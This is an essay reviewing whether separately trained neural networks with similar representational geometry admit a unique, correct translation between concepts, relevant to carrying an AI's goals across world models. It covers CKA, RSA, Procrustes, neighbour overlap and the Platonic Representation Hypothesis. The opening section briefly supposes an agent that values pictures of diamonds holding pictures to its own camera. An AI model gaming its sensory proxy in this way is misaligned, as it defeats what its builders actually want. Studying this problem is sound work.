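# Similar representational geometry and the existence of a unique translation between concepts

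## World models, representations and the problem of carrying values between them

A world model, or ontology, is the set of states, objects or concepts that an agent uses to describe the world, together with the relations between them. Two agents can describe the same world in different terms, as when a chemist describes cooking in terms of atoms and bonds and a cook describes it in terms of simmering and burning. A translation maps the concepts of one world model to those of another, and it is one-to-one if every concept in each model has exactly one counterpart in the other.

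Several fields need such maps. Neuroscientists compare brains with one another and with computer models. Philosophers have argued since Locke about whether one person's red could be another's green. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, worry that a goal written in human concepts may not keep its meaning in a machine that uses different ones. Much of the recent optimism about such maps comes from the finding that separately trained neural networks arrange their concepts in similar patterns, but how far this supports translation is less clear than it looks.

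### Goals that lose their terms

A utility function gives each state of the world a number for how good that state is. The states come from the agent's world model, since the agent has no other list of them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) points out that this is a problem for any agent that can learn. If the agent replaces its world model with a better one, its old goal may not be well defined in the new terms. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that has been taught classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The goal depends on the movement of atoms, because temperature does. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, its goal no longer applies to anything in its model.

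An article on the forum LessWrong, *ontology identification*, works through a more detailed case. The goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, chosen because it seems to have a crisp definition: carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. Their program represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6, and the utility function counts the type-6 objects with exactly four type-6 neighbours. When evidence for nuclei appears, a sensible person would conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and keep making diamonds. The article calls this step utility rebinding and offers no formula for it.

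If the program can consider only universes made of classical atoms, its simplest remaining explanation of the data is an enormous computer, also built of classical atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the outer universe that contains this computer, and it is hard to guess what such an agent would do.

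Even a successful rebinding involves a choice. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. The old concept of carbon didn't settle whether carbon-14 counts, because nobody who held that concept knew about neutrons. The article compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, once one knows that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. Translating a goal therefore includes deciding what the goal should have been about.

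De Blanc considered avoiding this problem by defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever physics the agent believes, but found this unsatisfactory. The builders care about the world, and the inputs are only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. An agent that values pictures of diamonds can hold pictures in front of its own camera. *Ontology identification* expects the original problem to arise well before any revolution in physics, when a system merely finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

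### Four colours and two observers

In a neural network, a representation is the vector of numbers assigned to an input or a concept, each number being the activity of one artificial neuron. Two networks can be compared by the relations among the vectors inside each, but not by matching the vectors directly, because the first neuron of one network need not correspond to the first neuron of the other. Masafumi Oizumi, who studies colour experience, gave an everyday version of this idea in the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025): it is hard to explain what red is like, but easy to report that red is closer to pink than to green.

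Suppose two observers, Ana and Ben, each place four colours on a sheet of graph paper, so that a representation is just a pair of numbers. Ana puts red at (0, 0), pink at (3, 0), green at (0, 4) and blue at (3, 4). Ben puts red at (10, 2), pink at (10, 5), green at (6, 2) and blue at (6, 5). Not one position agrees. Yet anyone who takes a ruler to the two sheets will fill in the same table for both:

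| | red | pink | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| pink | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| green | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| blue | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

This table is a distance matrix, and it records the representational geometry of the four colours. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) defines that geometry as all the pairwise distances among the response patterns to a set of stimuli. The matrix stays the same if one renumbers the neurons or rotates the whole cloud of points. For example, Ben's sheet is Ana's after a quarter turn and a shift. The matrix can therefore be used to compare individuals, species, and brains with programs. It also discards a good deal of information, since quite different sets of neurons can produce the same geometry.

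In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) built matrices of this kind for 93 colours from the similarity judgments of 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people. When they drew two separate groups of 128 from the typical observers, the groups' matrices correlated at 0.88.

### Translation without a dictionary

Ana and Ben share the words "red" and "green", so they need no translation. Suppose the words were removed from Ben's sheet, leaving four unlabelled dots, and Ana had to put them back. If there were only three colours, red, pink and green, she could do it because the three distances between them, 3, 4 and 5, are all different. Red, for example, is the point where the 3 and the 4 meet. Only one of the six ways to pair the three colours with three dots fits these distances. Finding a translation from the internal structure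 of two systems, with no examples of matching items, is called unpaired translation.

The idea became attractive once researchers noticed that separately trained networks often acquire similar geometry, a tendency known as convergence. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) quotes one researcher's description of what they measure as "the similarity of similarities". *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives the boldest reading of the evidence, that networks of all kinds are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) conjectures that networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data end up so alike that one can learn a translation between them without matched pairs. It introduces vec2vec, a program that does this for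 text encoders (networks that turn a passage of text into a vector). The appeal for alignment is that if human concepts and a machine's concepts are arranged in the same pattern, perhaps nobody has to specify which concepts correspond.

There are reasons for caution about the claim that models' representations converge. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, objected in Quanta Magazine that a well-known test of convergence used Wikipedia pictures and captions that contain much the same information by design. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models increasingly agree on which items are related, but their agreement on the distances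 between items grows much less. This is a problem for any attempt to derive a translation between models from those distances.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, trace an older difficulty behind these findings to the philosopher W. V. Quine: two models can make exactly the same predictions and have radically different internals. They think that concepts largely converge by default in practice, but stress that observing convergence does not guarantee it. Eliezer Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic. According to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he mostly expects AI systems to use concepts fundamentally alien to human ones, "at least in the places which matter". Measured convergence is evidence against machine concepts being alien across the board, but much weaker evidence against their being alien in the places that matter, because a score averaged over thousands of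 captions can be high even when the few concepts that a goal depends on are badly mismatched.

### Existence, uniqueness, recoverability, correctness

Inferring that concepts can be translated because their geometries are similar conflates four questions. Does a good translation exist, one that roughly preserves the relations among the concepts? Is it the only one that preserves them this well? Can anyone find it from unpaired data? Is the translation they find the one they intended? Answering yes to one does not settle the next.

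Ana and Ben's four colours show that a translation can exist without being unique. The four points form a rectangle, and a rectangle fits onto itself in four ways. Without the labels, Ana can pair each colour with its true partner, or she can swap red with pink and green with blue, red with green and pink with blue, or red with blue and pink with green. All four pairings reproduce every number in the table, so measuring these distances more carefully can't show which is correct. Before blue was added, the other three colours had only one such pairing.

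A related case in philosophy is the inverted spectrum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* illustrates it by rotating a circle of hues 180 degrees, which swaps red with green and blue with yellow. Human colour space is less symmetrical than this circle. For instance, the most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, so an inverted observer would be detectable because they would judge the reverse.

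Even if exactly one matching of the 93 colours fits two particular people best, it is hard to find. There are about 10^144 one-to-one matchings, so Kawakita and colleagues used a search procedure that can stop at a local optimum, and ran it 200 times for each comparison. No participant judged more than 162 of the 4,371 colour pairs. The researchers estimated that matching two individuals would take more than 4,000 judgments from each, so they matched only groups. A unique translation between two given people may well exist, but the researchers could not have found it with these data.

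A translation can be easy to find and still be wrong. In the three-colour example, Ana's distances are 3 between red and pink, 4 between red and green, and 5 between pink and green. If Ben's eyes are slightly different, his distances might be 3 between red and pink, 4 between pink and green, and 5 between red and green. Exactly one matching preserves all the distances, and it takes a minute to find, but it pairs Ana's red with Ben's pink. If the translation was meant to carry "the colour of ripe tomatoes" from one to the other, it fails, and Ana could not tell this from the two tables of distances.

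Kawakita and colleagues matched a group of people with typical colour vision to a colour-blind group using only the distances between colours, and consulted the colour names afterwards to check the result. The two groups' distance matrices correlated at 0.66, yet the best-fitting match paired only one of the 93 colours (1.1%) with itself, which is no better than chance. This was partly because a close match between the groups did not exist. Reds and greens lie close together for the colour-blind group, and the matches across groups fitted worse than those within either group. Still, few people would have expected a chance-level result from a correlation of 0.66.

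A wrong correspondence can do harm even when the goal is harmless. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines a drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the delivery address.

### Why average agreement is not enough for a utility function

With a translation between two world models, transferring a utility function from the old one to the new one is simple. Each state in the new model gets the utility of the corresponding state in the old one. Any error in the translation can then become an error about what is good, and how much that matters depends on which states it affects.

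De Blanc's paper contains a small example that makes the point well, though he used it for another purpose. An agent stands in a corridor of four squares and wants to be at the right-hand end, so the utilities from left to right are 0, 0, 0, 1. Reverse the corridor. Every distance between squares stays the same, and so any score based on distances reports perfect agreement, but the utilities now read 1, 0, 0, 0 and the agent walks to the wrong end and stays there. (De Blanc's agent can see which end it has reached. The distances alone do not contain that information.)

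Rare errors can do just as much harm. Suppose one state in a world of 1,000 is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, and a translation swaps the good state with a worthless one but gets everything else right. The translation is correct for 998 states, and its average error in utility is 0.002, but an agent that looks for the state with the highest translated utility will choose the worthless one every time. A goal that depends on an average over many objects, such as the temperature of a room, could tolerate a few mismatches without much harm.

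The results of Jha and colleagues show that, in practice, a high average score may reveal little about whether translations can be matched to the right texts. They scored translations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the translated vector points in the same direction as the true one. When vec2vec translated from an encoder called GTR to another called E5, on the kind of text used in training, the mean score was 0.83, and the true vector was the one nearest to the translation for 84% of texts. On hospital records the mean was 0.82, but the true vector was nearest only about 1% of the time. This is probably because E5's vectors all point in roughly the same direction, so even a poor translation scores high. A rival method also averaged 0.83 between the same two encoders, although its matches were barely better than a random shuffle.

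Some wrong matches are partly correct. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) describes mappings between human and machine representations that get the category right but the individual object wrong. Such a mapping might preserve a goal about vehicles in general but would lose one about ambulances.

Similar geometry therefore describes the whole pattern of distances between concepts, while a utility function may depend on only a few of those concepts. Besides similar geometry, what must be true of two world models for there to be a single translation between them that people can find, that is the one they intended, and that is accurate for the concepts the utility function depends on?

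## What similarity scores measure

When researchers report that two networks have similar geometry, their evidence is usually a similarity score, one number computed from both networks' responses to the same items. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) gathered about 100 such scores from 14 software packages. Five are enough to show the main approaches, and they differ mainly in which changes to a representation leave the score unchanged.

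All five start from the same data. Both networks process the same n items, such as photographs, and their responses form two tables, X and Y, each with one row per item and one column per neuron. Row 7 of X and row 7 of Y are responses to the same photograph, so the rows correspond across the tables, but the columns have no natural correspondence.

### Five scores and what they ignore

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed representational similarity analysis, or RSA, in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). It compares distance matrices like the one for Ana and Ben's colours, so nobody has to decide which unit of a computer model corresponds to which recording site in a brain:

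RSA(X, Y) = correlation of d_X(i, j) with d_Y(i, j), over all pairs of items i < j

Here d_X(i, j) is the distance between items i and j in the first network. With ordinary straight-line distances, rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly resizing a representation doesn't change the score. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) gives Spearman's as the traditional choice of correlation. Spearman's correlation uses only the rank order of the distances, so stretching or squeezing that preserves that order doesn't change the score either.

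Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, comes from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. After subtracting each neuron's mean response from its column, one computes

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. (This is the linear version, which nearly everyone uses.) The same number comes out if one takes the n-by-n table of dot products between items in each network and computes the cosine between the two tables, so CKA also compares relations among items. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations, reflections, shifts and overall size.

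Stretching one direction of a representation relative to the others changes CKA but not some older scores. One of these, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), finds the combinations of neurons that correlate best across two networks, and is unchanged by any invertible linear transformation. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score with this property gives the same result whatever a layer represents, once the layer has as many independent neurons as there are items. They also trained ten image networks with identical architecture from different random starting weights and, for each layer of one network, used each score to find the most similar layer in another. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the variants of CCA between 1.4% and 15.1%. This result was a major reason CKA became the standard score.

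The Procrustes distance takes the geometry more literally. Rotate or reflect one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measure what is left over:

d(X, Y) = minimum over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

where Q can be any combination of rotations and reflections. Centring the data first removes shifts, and rescaling both tables to ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1 removes overall size, after which the distance lies between 0 and √2. Williams and colleagues treat this as one member of a family of shape metrics. One chooses the set of transformations to ignore and minimises over that set. If Q may only reorder neurons, the comparison becomes stricter. If one first equalises the variance in all directions, it becomes looser and close to CCA. Every member of the family obeys the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third must be fairly close to each other. RSA, CKA and CCA in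 their usual forms offer no such guarantee.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, the score on which *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* relied, uses far less of the geometry. For each item i, list its k nearest items in each network, and average the share that the two lists have in common:

overlap(X, Y) = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

This ignores anything that leaves the lists unchanged, which can include very large changes in the distances between items that are far apart.

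A rotation mixes the neurons together, so none of these scores can register whether two networks have similar individual neurons. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, designed a score that does:

d(X, Y) = square root of the minimum over P of Σ P_ab ‖x_a − y_b‖²

Here x_a is column a of X, which contains one neuron's responses to all the items, and P_ab is the amount of neuron a that is matched to neuron b. The matched amounts must sum to 1/N_X for each neuron in the first network and 1/N_Y for each neuron in the second, where N_X and N_Y are the numbers of neurons. If N_X = N_Y, the best P pairs neurons one to one; otherwise it has to split some neurons between several matches. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the distance, but rotating the responses can change it. Khosla and Williams used this distance and found that the response patterns of individual neurons recur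 across networks more than chance would predict, even in deep layers.

The soft matching distance is the only one of the five that searches for a matching. It matches neurons, and the search is easy because the items are shared. The mismatch between neuron a and neuron b is the difference between their responses to the same photographs, which does not depend on how the other neurons are paired. When the items are unlabelled, their pairings can't be judged separately in this way. Whether Ana's red fits a given dot on Ben's sheet depends on where all her other colours go.

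### The pairing is an input

Kornblith and colleagues define X and Y as responses to the same n examples, and the other scores also require this. A high score therefore shows that the given pairing of items fits, but other pairings could fit as well or better.

A small example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose two systems both place the concepts A, B, C and D on a line, at 0, 1, 4 and 6. The six distances, in the order AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD, are (1, 4, 6, 3, 5, 2). All six are different, so the correct pairing is the only one that preserves them all. Now exchange A and B in the second system, so that A is at 1 and B is at 0. The distances become (1, 3, 5, 4, 6, 2). Their correlation with the original list is 15.5/17.5, or about 0.89, although half the points are wrongly matched. (Spearman's correlation is the same, since both lists contain the numbers 1 to 6.)

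Other pairings of the same four points do stranger things:

| Pairing | Points matched correctly | Correlation of distances | CKA | Procrustes distance | Neighbour overlap, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B exchanged | 2 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 1 |
| whole order reversed | 0 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 1 |
| A and D exchanged | 2 | −0.14 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0 |

Reversing the order matches every point wrongly, yet it gives the same correlation as exchanging only A and B, and better CKA and Procrustes scores. This is because the positions 0, 1, 4 and 6 nearly match their mirror image, and these scores ignore reflections. Neighbour overlap with k = 1 is perfect for the correct pairing and both of these wrong ones, because it depends only on nearest neighbours, and all three pairings preserve the fact that A and B are each other's nearest neighbours, as are C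 and D. Eight of the 24 possible pairings have perfect overlap. The soft matching distance does separate the reversal from the correct pairing, because it distinguishes a neuron whose response rises along the line from one whose response falls. But for the exchange of A and B, it is 0.30, the same as the Procrustes distance.

How much a wrong pairing lowers a similarity score depends on how far it moves the points, and hardly at all on how many it moves. Exchanging A with D mispairs as many points as exchanging A with B, but it sharply lowers every score in the table. A high score is therefore decent evidence that no concept has moved very far, but weak evidence against a swap of nearby concepts or a rearrangement that nearly preserves the whole pattern.

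Similarity can also be scored separately for each item. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Object representations match closely between man and monkey* does this for images shown to both species. It correlates each image's 91 distances to the other images in the human data with the same distances in the monkey data, and defines the image's inconsistency as (1 − r)², where r is that correlation. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) offers an item-by-item relative of CKA for neural networks. Such scores are useful for finding items that two networks represent differently when the pairing is known to be right, but they can be badly misleading when it is wrong. With A and B exchanged, the per-item correlations are 0.99 for both A and B, 0.88 for D, and only 0.50 for C, even though C is matched correctly and A and B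 are not. The exchange leaves A's and B's distances to the other points nearly unchanged, but it reverses which of the two is closer to C.

### Comparing a score with chance

A score of 0.5 means little until one knows what unrelated networks would score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, work this out and find that the answer depends on the size of the networks. If X and Y are pure noise with d neurons each, the quantity in the numerator of CKA does not average to zero. For two such layers CKA comes to roughly d/(n + d), so 1,000 neurons and 1,000 items give about 0.5 with no relationship whatever, and 10,000 items give about 0.09. Wider networks can therefore look more alike merely because they are wider. For neighbour overlap the chance level is k/(n − 1), whatever the width. (For the four points it is 1/3, which is indeed the average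 over the 24 pairings: eight score 1 and sixteen score 0.)

Depth adds a second bias. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so there is a greater chance that one pair will score high by luck and be mistaken for evidence of real similarity.

Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the rows of Y many times, recomputing the score each time, and setting the zero point at a high percentile of the shuffled scores. If the reported figure is a maximum over layers, they take the maximum for every shuffle too. After this correction, much of the apparent convergence measured by the global scores disappears, but agreement about which items are neighbours remains.

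If the given pairing scores higher than pairings made by shuffling rows, the two networks are related, but another pairing might still score about as well. A random shuffle leaves one item in its right place on average, however many items there are, so practically all shuffled pairings are almost entirely wrong. The best wrong pairing might exchange a few close neighbours or flip a nearly symmetrical pattern, and random shuffling has next to no chance of finding it among 1,000 items. Testing uniqueness would require a deliberate search for that pairing.

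### High scores that miss information, and low scores that miss agreement

Even with the right pairing, two representations can get a high similarity score despite differing in ways that matter. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested whether scores respond to changes that affect what a network can do. They took the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google, and deleted its principal components (the independent directions along which the responses vary), starting with the smallest. At each step they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the layer's responses, to tell positive from negative sentences. They counted a change as detectable once the score showed a larger difference than it shows between two BERT models trained from different random starting points.

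CKA did not detect the change until 97% of the components had been deleted, and by then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The Procrustes distance detected it when about 85% of the components were gone and accuracy was 70%. A weighted form of CCA detected it at about 55% and 75%, but it failed the opposite test because it rated the seventh layers of two differently initialised models as further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

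Ding and colleagues then correlated the scores with differences in performance across 30,480 comparisons. On the deletion task, the rank correlation was 0.86 for Procrustes, 0.87 for the weighted CCA and 0.75 for CKA. The correlations were much weaker for behaviour on unfamiliar data. One set of 100 fine-tuned BERT models performed alike on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on sentences built to expose a shortcut ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The correlations for this set were between 0.46 and 0.57. On a test of numerical reasoning, with models that also differed in their pretraining, no correlation exceeded 0.13, and for image networks tested on corrupted pictures the highest was 0.06. Two networks can thus score as similar on familiar inputs but behave differently on unfamiliar ones, where their agreement would matter most for translating a goal.

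CKA is insensitive to changes in small principal components because it weights each component by the square of its variance. Cloos and colleagues calculated that if noise of the same size replaces a single component, CKA falls to about the sum of the remaining λ² divided by the sum of all λ², where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the components' variances. For example, if there are two components with variances 9 and 1, and noise replaces the smaller one, CKA is 81/82, or 0.99, while a Procrustes score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 would be 0.71. If the distinction that matters to a goal lies in the smaller component, CKA will barely fall when that distinction is lost.

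They also tested the scores by starting from random numbers and adjusting them step by step to make them more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. They did this for five sets of recordings and checked whether a decoder could read the monkey's task from the artificial data. In one experiment, the monkey had to attend to either the colour or the motion of a field of dots. The artificial data could reach a CKA close to 1 without encoding which of the two it was as well as the real neurons did. The score at which the data carried most of the task information also differed between sets of recordings. An angular Procrustes score above 0.5 was enough for one set, but another needed more than 0.8. A high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse.

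Artificial data tuned to a score are an extreme case, and there is no obvious reason why a trained network would have exactly the properties that raise CKA. Still, the deletion experiment showed the same weakness in an ordinary language model. Selecting or training networks for high similarity to human data would also be a form of this tuning.

The error can go the other way too. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that one can drive the CKA between a representation and a copy of itself close to zero by moving a single point. Their theorem covers any subset. Keep a share ρ of the items in place, where ρ is at most a half, and push the rest a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

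ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of the unmoved points‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √D

where D is the effective number of dimensions. Because CKA ignores shifts, pushing all the points but one is the same as pushing that one the opposite way. With 10,000 items, an average point and D = 100, the limit is about 0.001. Yet every distance among the other 9,999 items is exactly what it was. One can even choose the direction so that a linear classifier separates two groups of items just as before, with the same margin.

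Davari and colleagues also raised and lowered CKA in trained networks without much change in the networks' behaviour. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes an earlier experiment that joined a trained network to itself through an adjustable linear layer and trained that layer to reduce CKA while keeping the network's performance. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy stayed essentially the same. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two systems lack a good translation. In the single-point case, matching each item to its own copy is still the right translation for every item.

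### Benchmarks of the scores themselves

Several groups have looked for a score that is better than the others. The largest effort is the benchmark *ReSi* (2024). Some of its tests check whether a score tracks differences in the networks' output, such as their accuracy. Others use networks trained so that the researchers know in advance which should be more alike. The benchmark has 14 architectures, each trained from 10 random starting points, on 7 datasets of images, text and graphs. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey since updated to cover these results, no score consistently beat the rest on the tests of output. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) uses the benchmark to compare a new family of scores with 24 existing ones, and describes performance as very task-dependent.

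Recent work gives further reasons to interpret individual similarity scores cautiously. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares CKA with stitching. Stitching feeds the output of one network's early layers into another network's late layers and checks whether the combined network still works. The two methods can give considerably different results, and the paper says that CKA values have no intuitive meaning. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that none of the standard measures suits representations that lie on strongly curved surfaces.

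Similarity scores also depend on the items used to measure them. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that whether similarity between networks carries over from one dataset to another depends mainly on their training objective, and much less on their architecture or size. A score measured on photographs of animals applies to those photographs, and may not extend to the states that a utility function ranks highest.

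You et al. reasonably conclude that a rise in one score does not show convergence in every aspect of geometry, so it matters which relations the score compares. Tests like those in *ReSi* vary the networks but keep the items paired, so a measure could rank first on all of them and still not show whether the translation is unique or a second pairing fits equally well.

### Scores as averages over readouts

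Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) give the best reason to trust these scores despite so many failures, in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They start from linear decoding, which tries to recover a quantity by taking a weighted sum of the neurons' responses. For a target z that assigns one number to each item, they find the best weights w for reading z from X and the best weights v for reading it from Y, with a penalty on large weights. They then compare the two readouts, Xw and Yv, by their dot product.

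CKA is exactly the normalised average similarity between the linear readouts of two networks, taken over random targets whose values for different items are uncorrelated and equally variable. Changing the penalty on the readout weights gives CCA instead. A high CKA therefore means that, on average over these targets, what one can read linearly from one network resembles what one can read from the other. Harvey and colleagues also proved that a small Procrustes distance forces the average difference between readouts to be small. But the average difference can be small even when the Procrustes distance is large, if the difference between the networks is spread over many dimensions. This fits the finding that high Procrustes similarity implies high CKA, but not the reverse.

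This is a good defence of the scores as summaries. It also explains the failures, because networks can agree on average over all targets while disagreeing on a particular one, such as the task the monkeys were doing or a utility function. Harvey and colleagues mention fixing the target z in advance, and they give a formula for the worst case over all targets, which is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the two networks' dot-product tables. Either would be more informative than the average for carrying values across.

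The four points on a line show how much the average and the worst case can differ. With A and B exchanged, CKA is 0.91. Suppose an agent cares only about getting A instead of B, so the target is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for the other two. The best linear readout falls from left to right in the first system, where A lies to the left of B, and rises in the second, where they are exchanged. The two readouts point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.96, and using the first system's readout unchanged in the second would rank B above A. Of all possible targets, this one gives the worst-case score. Even calculating that score requires knowing which row of Y is A, because the target must give each item the same number in both systems.

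## Evidence that separately trained networks converge

Researchers have applied these scores to hundreds of pairs of networks that different groups trained for different purposes. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by four researchers at MIT, claims that such networks are all approaching one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph of an event and a sentence about it are like two shadows of that event, and a network that models either kind of data well enough should, on this view, represent the event in the same way. The paper adds that convergence could let people find translations between networks without paired examples.

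"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three causes of convergence. First, fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on more tasks have less room to differ. Second, a larger network is more likely to contain a close approximation to the best representation, if there is a best one. Third, deep networks tend towards simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly, which narrows the choice among representations that fit the data equally well. In line with this, among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more of 19 test tasks had more similar representations, while the representations of weak networks varied.

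More data and more tasks can't remove every difference between networks. A linear autoencoder, for example, compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. Multiplying the first matrix by any invertible matrix V and the second by the inverse of V leaves every output unchanged, but can change the distances between the compressed vectors. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trained pairs of such networks from different starting points. With ordinary training, none of the 48 pairs agreed on distances or neighbours, whatever the size of the training set. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, the pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards. This favours simplicity over the quantity of data alone as the explanation for convergence, at least in a toy network. The results were less clear in image classifiers, where some networks agreed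 on neighbours without weight decay, which the researchers had not predicted.

### The argument from co-occurrence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also describes an idealised world in which convergence is exact. The world is a sequence of events, and each kind of sensor turns every event into exactly one observation, never the same one for two different events. A network sees pairs of observations and learns to tell those that occurred close together from those drawn at random. To do so it gives each observation a vector, and the best vectors satisfy

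f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that a nearby pair consists of a and b, P(a) and P(b) are the frequencies of each, and c is a constant. If fire and smoke each make up 10% of observations, and 4% of nearby pairs are fire with smoke, the dot product of their vectors is log 4, or 1.39, plus the constant. Pictures of fire and smoke occur together exactly as often as the words "fire" and "smoke" do in this world, so a picture network and a word network end up with the same dot products. The constant cancels when one computes distances, and so the two distance matrices are identical.

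In such a world, a perfect translation exists. The argument doesn't show that it is unique, because swapping two events with interchangeable statistics would leave every distance unchanged.

Real data on colours give some support. The researchers derived one arrangement of colours from how often they occur near each other in photographs and others from language models. All roughly matched the arrangement that people perceive. But most pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. The researchers point out that a sentence may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and that a belief in freedom of speech is hard to photograph. When they used more detailed captions, language models matched vision networks more closely, as one would expect if missing information partly explained the mismatch.

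The argument also needs both networks to have the same training objective. Shi and colleagues proved that in a finite version of this world, two common objectives lead to different distances. If a squared distance is D in one network, it is 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the other, where t is a training setting. This squeezes large distances together but keeps their order. They then trained real image networks with the two objectives on 500,000 pictures. None of the 64 pairs of networks agreed even on neighbours, within the tolerance they had set in advance.

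### What a score of 0.16 means

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in its main experiment, compared vision networks with language models from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. The vision networks processed 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, and the language models processed the captions. The score was the average fraction of an item's 10 nearest neighbours that the two networks shared, taken from the pair of layers that matched best. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision networks, and the relationship was roughly linear, but the score reached only about 0.16 out of 1.

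That is an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. The chance level is about 0.01, so there is certainly some relationship. The paper leaves open whether the rest of the gap is noise or major differences that still need explaining.

The researchers chose neighbour overlap after CKA had shown only a very weak trend. They reasoned that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be critical. Neighbour overlap is a sensible measure for describing what networks have in common, but it discards much of the information useful for unpaired translation, since the distances between unrelated items could help distinguish the right pairing from the wrong ones.

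A simple model shows that two networks can score 0.16 by agreeing only about broad topics. Suppose the 1,024 items fall into 16 topics of 64 items each, and each network draws an item's ten neighbours at random from the other items in its topic. The expected overlap is 10/63, or 0.16. Shuffling the pictures within their topics would leave the expected score unchanged, and there are more than 10^1,425 ways to do that. Real networks may agree about more than topics, but we can't tell from this score. It is evidence that a coarse translation exists, such as one that takes pictures of bridges to captions about bridges, but not that only one translation of the individual pictures fits.

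### Larger sets of items

Testing more items would show whether the networks agree on more than topics. With a million items in the same 16 topics, the overlap in the simple model falls to 0.00016 if one still counts ten neighbours. The overlap stays at 0.16 if the number of neighbours grows in proportion, to about a hundredth of the items.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) carried out this test in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items but looked for their neighbours among one million and then 15 million others. The overlap between OpenLLaMA and DINOv2, a vision network, fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 among 15 million items for the ten nearest neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest neighbour. When they counted 1% of the items as neighbours, the overlap hardly changed.

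Their car example explains the fall well. In a small set, there may be only one other car, and both networks place it nearest. In a large set, the nearest picture shows a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption describes the same model of car in any pose. Both choices are reasonable, but they don't match. An overlap of 0.008 is still far above both chance and what the 16 topics alone would give. However, most of the surviving matches the researchers looked at were near-duplicates, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

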